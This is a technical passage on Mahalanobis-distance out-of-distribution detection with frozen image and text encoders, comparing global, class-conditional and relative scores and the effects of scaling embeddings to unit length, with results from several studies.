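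By the rank argument, part of the improvement with encoder size could come from width alone, whatever the quality of the features. With 200 ID classes, clusters can affect up to 199 directions, which is 52% of the small DINOv3 model's 384 but only 19% of the large model's 1,024. The extra directions help only if OOD inputs deviate in them, because otherwise they dilute the signal. Projecting the large model's embeddings onto 384 random directions and refitting the Gaussian would help separate the effect of width from that of better features.

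### Rare groups within the ID data

Some legitimate inputs lie far from the rest. Suppose a small group of ID inputs lies ten standard deviations from the others along one axis, in 768 dimensions, and the threshold flags 5% of all ID inputs. The group's own share of the fitting data largely determines how the detector treats it:

| Group's share of the ID data | Average score above $d$ | Approximate share of the group flagged |
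|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 7% |
| 1% | 49 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 72% |

A larger group stretches the covariance enough for its members to get ordinary scores, as OOD inputs in the fitting data do. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data hardly affects the variance. Its members therefore score almost as high as a new class at the same distance, about 100 above $d$, and the score can't be used to separate the two. At the bank, customers who write in an uncommon dialect could be rejected far more often than others, even though the overall false alarm rate is 5%. Checking the false alarm rate separately for known groups would reveal the problem, and adding more examples of a group would reduce it.

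Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found such outlying embeddings among ImageNet's training images. In the feature they examined, these embeddings were on average farther from ID images than from iNaturalist's nature photographs. The team moved extreme coordinates of the training embeddings back to a chosen percentile, which lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour detector on iNaturalist by 5.65 percentage points. Doing the same before fitting a single Gaussian would reduce the variances, which could help detect OOD inputs but would also raise the scores of rare ID groups.

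### OOD inputs with the same embeddings as ID inputs

A detector that uses only embeddings can't distinguish an OOD input from an ID input if the encoder gives both the same embedding. If OOD and ID embeddings have the same distribution, any such detector has an AUROC of 0.5, whether it uses one Gaussian, many Gaussians or nearest neighbours. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls it feature collapse when an encoder maps OOD inputs into ID regions.

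Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. An encoder pretrained on varied images is more likely to learn the features that tell cats from dogs, but it can still discard other information. For example, DINO is trained on different crops of the same picture, which may make it less sensitive to unusual framing.

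To estimate how much overlap remains in larger encoders, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD embeddings, using examples of both. Even on the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC for ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. Their claim that the shortfall is irreducible is too strong, because a linear classifier can't separate two groups with the same mean but different spreads, while a Mahalanobis score can. The result still suggests that some near-OOD images are hard to distinguish from ID images using embeddings alone.

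ID and OOD embeddings can differ even when the Mahalanobis AUROC is low. Uppaal and colleagues split a news dataset into ID and OOD topics, which overlapped heavily in a plot of RoBERTa's original embeddings. The class-conditional Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.550, but a nearest-neighbour score on the same model reached 0.816, so the embeddings still contained information that helped distinguish the two groups.

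*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes a way to discourage collisions during training. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the distance between their embeddings has to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ measures distance between inputs and $d_F$ measures distance between embeddings. If $K_L > 0$, different inputs can't have identical embeddings. Users of a frozen encoder can't add this constraint because they can't change its weights. They can try another layer or another encoder, or give the detector information that the embedding lacks.

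## What class labels add

With class labels, a detector can measure how far an input lies from the nearest known class instead of from the centre of all the ID data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this class-conditional Mahalanobis score. It needs a mean $\mu_k$ for each class and the within-class covariance $S_w$, which all classes share:

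$$D_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top S_w^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad \text{score} = \min_k D_k(z)$$

At the bank, a message close to the average fraud report would score low even if it were far from the average of all messages. Choosing the class with the nearest mean also classifies the input. Lee and colleagues found this about as accurate as using the output layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN).

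### The case for a shared covariance

Lee and colleagues designed the score for classifiers that end in a softmax layer, which turns an embedding into class probabilities:

$$P(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z + a_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z + a_j)}$$

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give probabilities of exactly this form. To see why, expand the exponent of class $k$'s density:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}D_k(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^\top S_w^{-1}z + \mu_k^\top S_w^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top S_w^{-1}\mu_k$$

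The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes. The rest is linear in $z$, with weights $w_k = S_w^{-1}\mu_k$. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms wouldn't cancel. Lee and colleagues took the match with the softmax form as a sign that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier might follow Gaussians with a shared covariance.

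A softmax classifier is weak evidence that the embeddings are Gaussian, because many other distributions lead to the same class probabilities. Class densities of the form $h(z)\exp(w_k^\top z + c_k)$ give a softmax for any function $h$, since all classes share $h$ and it cancels. The Gaussian is only one choice of $h$, so a softmax classifier can be perfectly accurate even when its embeddings are far from Gaussian.

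Real classes also don't share a covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi raised this objection because of the spoke-shaped classes in their digit classifier. Linderman, Chen and Linderman tested it on a Vision Transformer in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025). They compared the covariances of every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found systematically larger differences than sampling error would produce. Some classes also varied more than average in most directions at once. If a class had twice the average variance in all 768 directions, its members would score about 1,536 on average instead of 768, and the detector would reject nearly all of them.

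Giving each class its own covariance would fix this, but 1,000 covariances in 768 dimensions have 295 million entries to estimate, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class. Linderman and colleagues instead pulled each class's covariance towards the shared one, by an amount learned from the data. This raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.898 to 0.906 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, but lowered it from 0.793 to 0.707 on ImageNet. With this little data per class, assuming a shared covariance can still give the better detector, even though the assumption is false.

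### How much the class means matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same AUROC of 0.9392 for the global and class-conditional scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The two scores can perform this similarly because the means of $K$ classes differ in at most $K-1$ directions.

Whiten the embeddings so that $S_w$ becomes the identity, then rotate them so that the between-class covariance $S_b$ is diagonal, with entries $b_j$. Let $x_j$ be the input's deviation from the global mean in direction $j$, and $m_{kj}$ the deviation of class $k$'s mean. Number the directions so that the class means differ only in the first $K-1$, and let $c(z)$ be the sum of $x_j^2$ over the rest. Then

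$$D_k(z) = c(z) + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}(x_j - m_{kj})^2, \qquad D_0(z) = c(z) + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{x_j^2}{1+b_j}$$

where $D_0$ is the global score. For ten classes and 512 dimensions, the two scores have 503 terms in common and differ in nine.

By the same algebra, wrong labels should do limited harm. If someone assigned the labels at random, every class mean would be close to the global mean, and the class-conditional score would nearly equal the global one. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised, and the Mahalanobis score still detected OOD images well, while detectors based on the classifier's confidence did not.

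Lee and colleagues also added two refinements. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then scores the image again, which tends to separate ID from OOD images further. The second takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with the weights learned from example inputs. With both refinements, the class-conditional score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.9914. Kamoi and Kobayashi got 0.9910 for the global score with the same refinements.

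They then compared the refined scores on six networks, with three OOD sets for each. When they tuned the detectors on examples from the OOD set used for testing, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.008. The results diverged when they tuned the detectors on SVHN and tested them on two unseen sets, TinyImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes):

| Network and ID data | Unseen OOD set | Class-conditional AUROC | Global AUROC |
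|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.984 | 0.930 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.719 | 0.741 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.878 | 0.894 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.584 | 0.851 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.434 | 0.767 |

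The global score beat the class-conditional score on three of these four networks, in one case by a wide margin. The class-conditional score was better on the fourth, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, and its lead grew when the detectors were tuned on LSUN and tested on SVHN (0.979 against 0.788).

It is unclear how much of this comes from the class means. Each detector learned its own layer weights from OOD examples, so a large gap may exist only because one set of weights transferred badly. All six networks had also been trained on the ID labels, so the labels had shaped the embeddings before either score was computed. The close results on familiar OOD sets therefore don't show that labels are unnecessary on a frozen encoder.

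### The relative Mahalanobis score

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the global score from the class-conditional one:

$$R(z) = \min_k D_k(z) - D_0(z)$$

This amounts to a likelihood ratio. If $p_k$ is the Gaussian density of class $k$ and $p_0$ the density of the single Gaussian, then

$$D_k(z) - D_0(z) = -2\log\frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} + \log\frac{\det\Sigma}{\det S_w}$$

The last term is the same for every input, so a high relative score means no class fits the input much better than the single Gaussian does.

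Subtracting the two sums from the previous section of algebra removes $c(z)$ completely:

$$R(z) = \min_k \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left[(x_j - m_{kj})^2 - \frac{x_j^2}{1+b_j}\right]$$

With ten classes, the relative score depends on only nine numbers per input, however long the embedding is. Adding the same ridge to both covariances doesn't change this, because they still differ by $S_b$. With 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions, there may be no direction that cancels exactly, but a direction nearly cancels if the class means barely differ along it.

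In Ren and colleagues' simulation with two classes in 1,024 dimensions, the relative score keeps only the one informative direction. The standard deviation of ID scores falls from 45 to about 1.4, while the average OOD score is still about 56 points higher than the average ID score. AUROC rises from 0.831 to 1.

On real data, Ren and colleagues compared the two scores on frozen encoders, including BiT, a pretrained convolutional network, and a BERT-style model pretrained on DNA:

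| Encoder | ID data | OOD data | Class-conditional AUROC | Relative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.867 | 0.899 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.714 | 0.818 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.836 | 0.912 |
| BERT | CLINC150 intents | Out-of-scope requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
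| DNA model | Known bacteria | Other bacteria | 0.485 | 0.604 |

The relative score did better in every comparison, though fine-tuning the encoders on the ID classes removed most of its advantage. It was also more stable during training. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the test accuracy of a small network for DNA sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but its class-conditional AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score's AUROC rose along with accuracy and ended at 0.690.

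### Why subtracting the label-free score can help

These gains pose a problem for label-free detection, because the relative score subtracts $D_0$ as uninformative background, and $D_0$ is the entire label-free score. For a given distance to the nearest class, a higher $D_0$ lowers the relative score and so makes an input look less likely to be OOD, and if that were right for all OOD inputs, the label-free detector would be useless.

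Subtracting $D_0$ helps when it removes more noise than signal. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, $D_0$ alone had an AUROC of 0.529, close to chance. It still varied from image to image, and $D_k$ shared much of that variation, so the subtraction removed noise and almost no signal. Far-OOD inputs often deviate in directions unrelated to the classes, and for these inputs the subtraction removes signal.

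Suppose $D_k$ has a standard deviation of 40 among ID inputs, $D_0$ has one of 39, and their correlation is 0.98. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 8. Consider two kinds of OOD input:

- A near-OOD input raises $D_k$ by 20 and leaves $D_0$ unchanged. It stands out by 0.5 standard deviations on the class-conditional score and by 2.5 on the relative score.
- A far-OOD input raises $D_k$ by 210 and $D_0$ by 200. It stands out by more than five standard deviations on either score alone, but by only 1.25 on the relative score.

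Rajasekaran and colleagues found a similar split with their label-free Mahalanobis detector, which was accurate on many far-OOD tasks but "far from satisfactory" on near-OOD ones.

Linderman and colleagues interpret the background Gaussian using a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model in which a new point always has some chance of belonging to an unseen cluster. They prove that the relative score closely tracks this model's log-odds of "known cluster" against "new cluster" when there is plenty of data and the class means are far apart compared with the variation within classes. The single Gaussian then describes members of an unseen class whose mean comes from the same distribution as the known means, such as another animal for an animal classifier. The relative score is therefore a test for near-OOD inputs. Random noise has a very low density under both alternatives, so the ratio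 can favor either one.

Far-OOD inputs may still deviate in the directions that separate classes, in which case the relative score can detect them too. Linderman and colleagues measured both scores on encoders that had learned the ID classes:

| ID data | Near-OOD, class-conditional | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, class-conditional | Far-OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.902 | 0.924 |
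| CIFAR-100 | 0.589 | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.926 |

The relative score raised AUROC more on near-OOD data, as expected from the explanation, but it did not lower AUROC on far-OOD data. The difference between near- and far-OOD data is therefore only a partial explanation.

### The encoder matters too

Janiak and colleagues compared the scores on 22 image encoders with ImageNet as ID. Averaged over five OOD sets, the relative score had a lower FPR95 than the class-conditional score on 15 of them. It helped most on encoders without fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. There were five of these, including three versions of BEiTv2 and EVA02, which learn partly by filling in hidden parts of images:

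| Encoder | Class-conditional FPR95 | Relative FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02, trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02, without that step | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| BEiTv2, trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 41.4% |

On the other 17 encoders, the two scores never differed by more than about six percentage points. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because a pretrained encoder has many features that don't distinguish the ID classes, and fine-tuning removes them, which leaves less for the subtraction to cancel.

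DINOv2 doesn't fit this account. It wasn't fine-tuned either, yet the relative score did worse on all five OOD sets. Perhaps DINOv2's global distance already separates ID from OOD images, so subtracting it discards signal. That would agree with the high label-free AUROCs that Barkley and colleagues report for its successor, DINOv3. This remains a guess, because Janiak and colleagues published the global score's results only as plots.

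They also found that the relative score's error rate correlated most with the spectrum of the within-class covariance, while the global score's correlated most with the spectra of the total and between-class covariances. The class-conditional score fell between the two. An encoder that works well with labels may therefore be a poor choice for label-free detection.

### Labels on a frozen encoder

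Class means can be useful even if the encoder never learned the classes. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested this with ReMaD, their class-conditional score that discards low-variance directions. One of their ID sets, MIDOG, contains microscope images of breast cancer in three classes: dividing cells, cells that look like them, and background tissue. Three CLIP-type encoders classified these images with only 22–31% accuracy by matching them to captions. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean on the same frozen embeddings raised accuracy to 81–84%.

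For near-OOD detection on MIDOG, OpenAI's CLIP had an AUROC of 0.600 with Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, 0.881 with the full class-conditional Mahalanobis score, and 0.887 with ReMaD. Most of the improvement came from the covariance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu didn't test the global or relative score, so we can't tell from their results how much the labels themselves helped detection.

Other current work also relies on labels. *MahaVar* (2026) computes an input's distance to each class from the same class means and shared covariance as Lee and colleagues, then uses how much those distances vary.

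### Options without labels

A user without labels can't apply the relative score as is. Treating all the data as one class makes $D_k$ and $D_0$ identical, so every input scores zero. The user needs either a substitute for the classes or a different background.

Without labels, a clustering algorithm such as k-means can sort the ID embeddings into groups, which the detector then treats as classes. However, k-means finds groups even where there are none. For example, cutting a single Gaussian in half at its mean leaves each half with only 36% of the original variance across the cut, so deviations in that direction count almost three times as much. The choice of clusters matters even more with the relative score, because only the directions that separate them remain. If the clusters reflect lighting or sentence length, the score will reflect those properties too.

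A Dirichlet process mixture does not need a fixed number of clusters in advance. Di Salvo and colleagues cite work by Schulthess and Konukoglu that uses such a mixture to cluster DINO embeddings for anomaly detection. Linderman and colleagues cite another label-free detector, by Kim and colleagues (2024), which fits many of these mixtures to random projections of the data. The projections leave fewer covariance entries to estimate for each mixture.

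The other option is to fit the background Gaussian to a broad collection of unlabelled inputs, such as general text for the bank's assistant. The score is the distance to the bank's messages minus the distance to the background. Suppose both Gaussians have the same mean, and an input differs from it by 1 in a single direction. If banking messages have variance 0.04 in that direction and general text has variance 4, the difference adds 25 − 0.25 = 24.75 to the score. If both have variance 0.04, it adds nothing, even though the input is five standard deviations from the mean of both. The background corpus therefore has to vary in the ways that future OOD inputs will. An input unlike both corpora, such as a page of corrupted characters, could still pass unnoticed, so the plain label-free score is worth keeping as a second check.

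## Embedding length, covariance spectrum and differences between encoders

Image classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly as encoders for a Mahalanobis detector. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compare several, with ImageNet as ID and NINCO as near-OOD. SwinV2-B, an image Transformer, has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, but its class-conditional score has an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT trained with a recipe called augreg has 84.5% accuracy and an FPR95 of 31.3%. Architecture and pretraining can't fully explain such gaps, because another ViT, augreg2, has the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights as augreg, yet has an FPR95 of 69.8% with 85.1% accuracy. The two differ only in the learning rate and image augmentation used for fine-tuning.

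Müller and Hein trace much of the difference to embedding length, $\|z\|$, which is an embedding's Euclidean distance from the origin.

### How length distorts the score

If embeddings followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, they would usually all have nearly the same length. Their squared length would average $\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, with a variance of

$$2\sum_i \lambda_i^2 + 4\sum_i \lambda_i (u_i^\top\mu)^2$$

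If embeddings were Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each of 768 directions and a mean 100 units from the origin, their lengths would average 103.8, with a standard deviation of 1. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians that the detector fits to SwinV2-B's classes and found that their lengths varied little. The lengths of the real embeddings varied much more, both within and between classes, and had a heavy tail.

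To see what this does to the label-free score, suppose each embedding is

$$z = s\,(a + e)$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector, $e$ is a random deviation with mean 0 and covariance $A$, and $s$ is an independent random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $\tau$. The mean of the embeddings is then $a$, and their covariance is

$$\Sigma = \tau^2\, a a^\top + (1+\tau^2)A$$

Varying lengths therefore stretch the covariance mainly along the line from the origin through the mean. A Gaussian can represent that stretch, but it cannot represent how the factor $s$ also scales the deviations in every other direction. As a result, long embeddings score high and short ones score low.

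Take $A = I$, $d = 768$, $\|a\| = 100$ and $\tau = 0.2$, and let the OOD inputs differ only in that $e$ has 50% more variance. The average scores at different lengths are:

| Factor $s$ | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 191 | 283 |
| 1 | 738 | 1,106 |
| 2 | 2,975 | 4,450 |

An OOD input of half the usual length scores 283, far below the overall ID average of 768. Even the zero vector is easily accepted as ID, because it differs from the ID mean in only one direction, and the variation in length has increased the variance in that direction. Averaged over all lengths, OOD inputs score only 1.3 ID standard deviations above ID inputs. If every input had the usual length ($s = 1$), the gap would be almost ten standard deviations.

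SwinV2-B behaves much like this model. Its class-conditional scores rose with embedding length for both ID and OOD images. When Müller and Hein doubled the length of the OOD embeddings and left the ID embeddings unchanged, the detector caught every OOD image. When they halved the length of the OOD embeddings or shrank it to zero, the detector classified every OOD image as ID.

Mahalanobis detectors can miss images that look easy to detect, such as a plain black square, probably because these images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. Across 17 kinds of synthetic image, the class-conditional score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 kinds with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a CLIP-based ViT. Short embeddings are not a reliable sign of OOD inputs, though, because the natural photographs in NINCO often had longer embeddings than ImageNet's.

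### Scaling embeddings to unit length

The remedy that Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++ is to divide every embedding by its length, both before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring a new input. Only the embedding's direction then matters. For SwinV2-B, this lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT had without scaling. Average FPR95 also fell in the larger tests:

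| Score and ID data | OOD data | Encoders | Original length | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, ImageNet | Five OpenOOD sets | 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Class-conditional, ImageNet | NINCO only | 44 | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Relative, ImageNet | Five OpenOOD sets | 44 | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Class-conditional, CIFAR-100 | Six sets | 8 | 52.5% | 44.1% |

Scaling improved the class-conditional score for 41 of the 44 encoders on the five OpenOOD sets, lowering FPR95 by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The largest drop was from 95.5% to 44.5%, for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective. Without that network, the average drop is still 6.6 points. Scaling also brought FPR95 below 10% on all 17 kinds of synthetic image for SwinV2-B, the CLIP-based ViT and ConvNeXtV2.

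Part of the gain from scaling may come from making the classes' covariances more alike. The class-conditional score assumes that all classes share a covariance, and classes whose embedding lengths vary a lot violate this. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions. For SwinV2-B, scaling reduced it from 0.26 to 0.12, or from about 51% to 35% as a root-mean-square difference. False alarms also became more evenly distributed, with the ID images rejected at the 95% threshold coming from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

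### When discarding length loses signal

Two of the three encoders that got worse were ViTs trained with augreg. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

For the base-size augreg ViT, ID lengths hardly vary and don't correlate with the score, so unit-length scaling has little to correct. It can still remove useful information, because an unusual length is strong evidence of an OOD input when ID inputs all have nearly the same length. In the model above, reducing $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the score of the zero vector from 25 to 2,000. Removing this information is a plausible reason for the losses, but Müller and Hein don't test this directly.

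Scaling could also make detection worse if OOD embeddings are consistently longer than ID ones, because it removes the extra length that raises their scores, as in the experiment that doubled their length. NINCO's embeddings were often longer than the ID ones, yet scaling reduced the average error on NINCO. For most encoders, then, the variation in length hurt detection more than the extra length helped it.

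### Partial scaling

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, an early version of their study of 22 image encoders, proposed a family of transformations that includes both options:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

Dividing an embedding $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. The embedding is unchanged at $\beta = 0$ and has unit length at $\beta = 1$. For two embeddings of lengths 10 and 20, the ratio of the longer to the shorter is 2 at $\beta = 0$, 1.41 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = -1$ the ratio grows to 4. When $\beta$ is above 1, the originally longer embedding becomes the shorter one, and at $\beta = 2$ it is half as long as the other.

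As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out, unit-length scaling has no setting to choose. This family needs a value of $\beta$, which Janiak and colleagues select for each encoder from labelled ID data in the 2026 version of their study, using a rule explained below. Over 12 encoders and five OOD sets, the class-conditional score's FPR95 averaged 37.2% with no scaling, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the selected $\beta$. Most of the improvement from unit length to the selected $\beta$ was on near-OOD data, where FPR95 fell from 59.0% to 57.8%, compared with 20.6% to 20.2% on far-OOD data.

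The advantage over unit length was smaller, at 0.4 percentage points, on a larger set of 21 encoders. The results for individual encoders are more informative than the average:

| Encoder | No scaling | Unit length | Selected $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| ViT, base, augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT, large, augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02, not fine-tuned | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
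| EVA02, large, fine-tuned | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of 21 encoders | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

Scaling embeddings to unit length again made detection worse with the augreg ViTs, by about as much as Müller and Hein found. The rule for selecting $\beta$ avoided almost all of that loss, but it did badly on the large EVA02, where leaving the embedding lengths unchanged worked best. Compared with scaling to unit length, the selected $\beta$ was better on 13 encoders, worse on six and equal on two.

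Tuning $\beta$ could help more than scaling embeddings to unit length. In the 2025 version, Janiak and colleagues searched for the best value using the test OOD data, and average FPR95 fell to 35.8%, from 39.2% with unit-length embeddings on the same encoders. The best value varied widely between encoders and also between OOD sets, so no single $\beta$ per encoder can achieve all of this gain.

### Splitting the score into length and stretch

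The 2026 version also separates the score into two factors. Let $\delta = z - \mu$ be the embedding's deviation from the mean, so $\|\delta\|$ is its distance from the centre of the ID data and not from the origin. The score is the sum of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, and the $y_i^2$ add up to $\|\delta\|^2$. Dividing and multiplying by $\|\delta\|^2$ gives

$$S(z) = \|\delta\|^2\, W(z), \qquad W(z) = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{y_i^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

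The shares $p_i$ describe how the deviation divides among the eigenvectors. They add up to 1, so the stretch factor $W$ is an average of the inverse variances, weighted by these shares. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.04, the point (4, 0) has a squared deviation of 16 and a stretch of 0.25, while (0, 1) has a squared deviation of 1 and a stretch of 25.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so over ID inputs

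$$\mathrm{Var}[\log S] = \mathrm{Var}[\log\|\delta\|^2] + \mathrm{Var}[\log W] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\log\|\delta\|^2, \log W]$$

A large total means that ordinary ID inputs get very different scores, which makes OOD inputs harder to distinguish. Janiak and colleagues measured the three terms for many encoders and values of $\beta$. Both variances differed considerably between cases, and the covariance was mostly negative. This makes sense because an ID embedding far from the mean usually differs from it along high-variance directions, which have small weights, so the two factors partly cancel.

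The stretch varies because the eigenvalues differ and the share of the deviation along each eigenvector differs between inputs. If all eigenvalues were equal, $W$ would be the same for every input. Replacing each input's shares with the ID average reduced the variance of $\log W$ to zero. Rotating the deviations at random changed the variance of $\log W$ substantially while leaving $\|\delta\|$ the same.

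The factorisation is exact, but it doesn't explain why detection is good or bad. Whitening the embeddings makes every $\lambda_i$ equal to 1, so $W$ becomes 1 and all the variation moves into $\|\delta\|$, without changing any score. How the variation divides between length and stretch therefore depends on the coordinates the encoder uses for its embeddings.

### Predicting which encoders work

Classification accuracy predicts detection performance poorly, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the ID embeddings that predicts it better. The best predictor they report is the product of two measurements.

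Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the data occupy around a typical embedding. In $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$, so the rate of growth reveals $m$. If $r_j$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$m_k(z) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

averaged over the dataset, with $k$ between 10 and 100. The other measurement is the slope $s$ of the within-class spectrum. It comes from fitting a straight line, $\log\lambda_i \approx c + s\,i$, to the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance $S_w$ in descending order. If each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before, $s$ is about −0.01, and with a local dimension of 10 the product $m|s|$ is 0.1.

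Encoders with a smaller product tended to have a lower FPR95. The 2025 version reports Spearman rank correlations between the two of 0.85 for the class-conditional score, 0.74 for the global score and 0.72 for the relative score.

These correlations are strong, but they come from only 22 encoders. If the encoders were independent, an approximate 95% interval would be 0.66 to 0.94 for the class-conditional score and 0.45 to 0.89 for the global one. They aren't independent, since six are versions of EVA02 and four are versions of DeiT3. Choosing this product from many candidates could also have inflated the correlations. The paper lists five estimates of dimension and ten spectral measures for each of three matrices, which can form 150 products. If these products were independent and unrelated to detection, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.6 on 22 encoders. Chance is therefore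 unlikely to explain all of the 0.85, but the correlation would probably be lower on new encoders.

The rule for choosing $\beta$ computes the same product after scaling, over a range of $\beta$ values. It averages the products at the two ends of the range and picks the $\beta$ in between whose product is farthest from that average. For most encoders this is the value with the largest product, even though encoders with small products detect better. The correlation between encoders therefore can't justify the rule for a single encoder.

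Janiak and colleagues instead connect the rule to the variance of $\log S$. For each encoder, they fitted this variance with a formula based on local dimension and the spectrum, then checked whether the formula's values rose and fell with the variance as $\beta$ changed. The median rank correlation was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the formula tracked the variance poorly for many encoders. The rule's FPR95 results support it better than this explanation does.

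### What carries over to the label-free score

The improvements from scaling to unit length are all for scores that use class labels, and nearly all the encoders had learned ImageNet's classes. Under the model $z = s(a+e)$, varying lengths are also a problem for the global score. The benefit of making class covariances more alike may not carry over, because the global score does not rely on their being equal. Of the two encoders in the table above that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, EVA02 improved greatly with unit length and DINOv2 got slightly worse.

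Barkley and colleagues don't scale embeddings to unit length. Their image embeddings come after layer normalisation, which gives every embedding a length of $\sqrt{d}$ and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. If the scale were the same for every coordinate and the shift were zero, all embeddings would have the same length and unit-length scaling would make no difference. However, the standard ViT ends with the same step, and Müller and Hein still found large differences in embedding length in three of the four base-size ViTs they compared.

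The length of a mean-pooled text embedding also depends on how similar its token vectors are. Averaging four orthogonal unit vectors gives a vector of length 0.5, while averaging four identical unit vectors gives a vector of length 1. Sentences with more varied tokens may therefore have shorter embeddings. Both scaling studies tested only image encoders, so whether scaling helps on text is an open question.

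A user without labels can still check for the problem on held-out ID inputs:

| Measurement | Needs labels? | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between $\|z\|$ and the score | No | A strong one suggests trying unit length |
| Score of the zero vector, $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ | No | Far below $d$: very short embeddings will pass |
| Variance of $\log S$ | No | Gaussian data would give about $2/d$ |
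| Local intrinsic dimension | No | Half of the published predictor |
| Spectrum of the total covariance | No | Correlates with the global score's error rate |
| Spectra within and between classes | Yes | The within-class slope is the other half of the predictor |

Since the global score's error rate correlated mainly with the total and between-class spectra, the slope of the total covariance is a natural substitute for the within-class slope, though none of these studies tested the $\beta$ rule with it. None of the measurements shows where OOD inputs will lie in the embedding space, so they can be used to spot a problem but not to confirm that detection will work.

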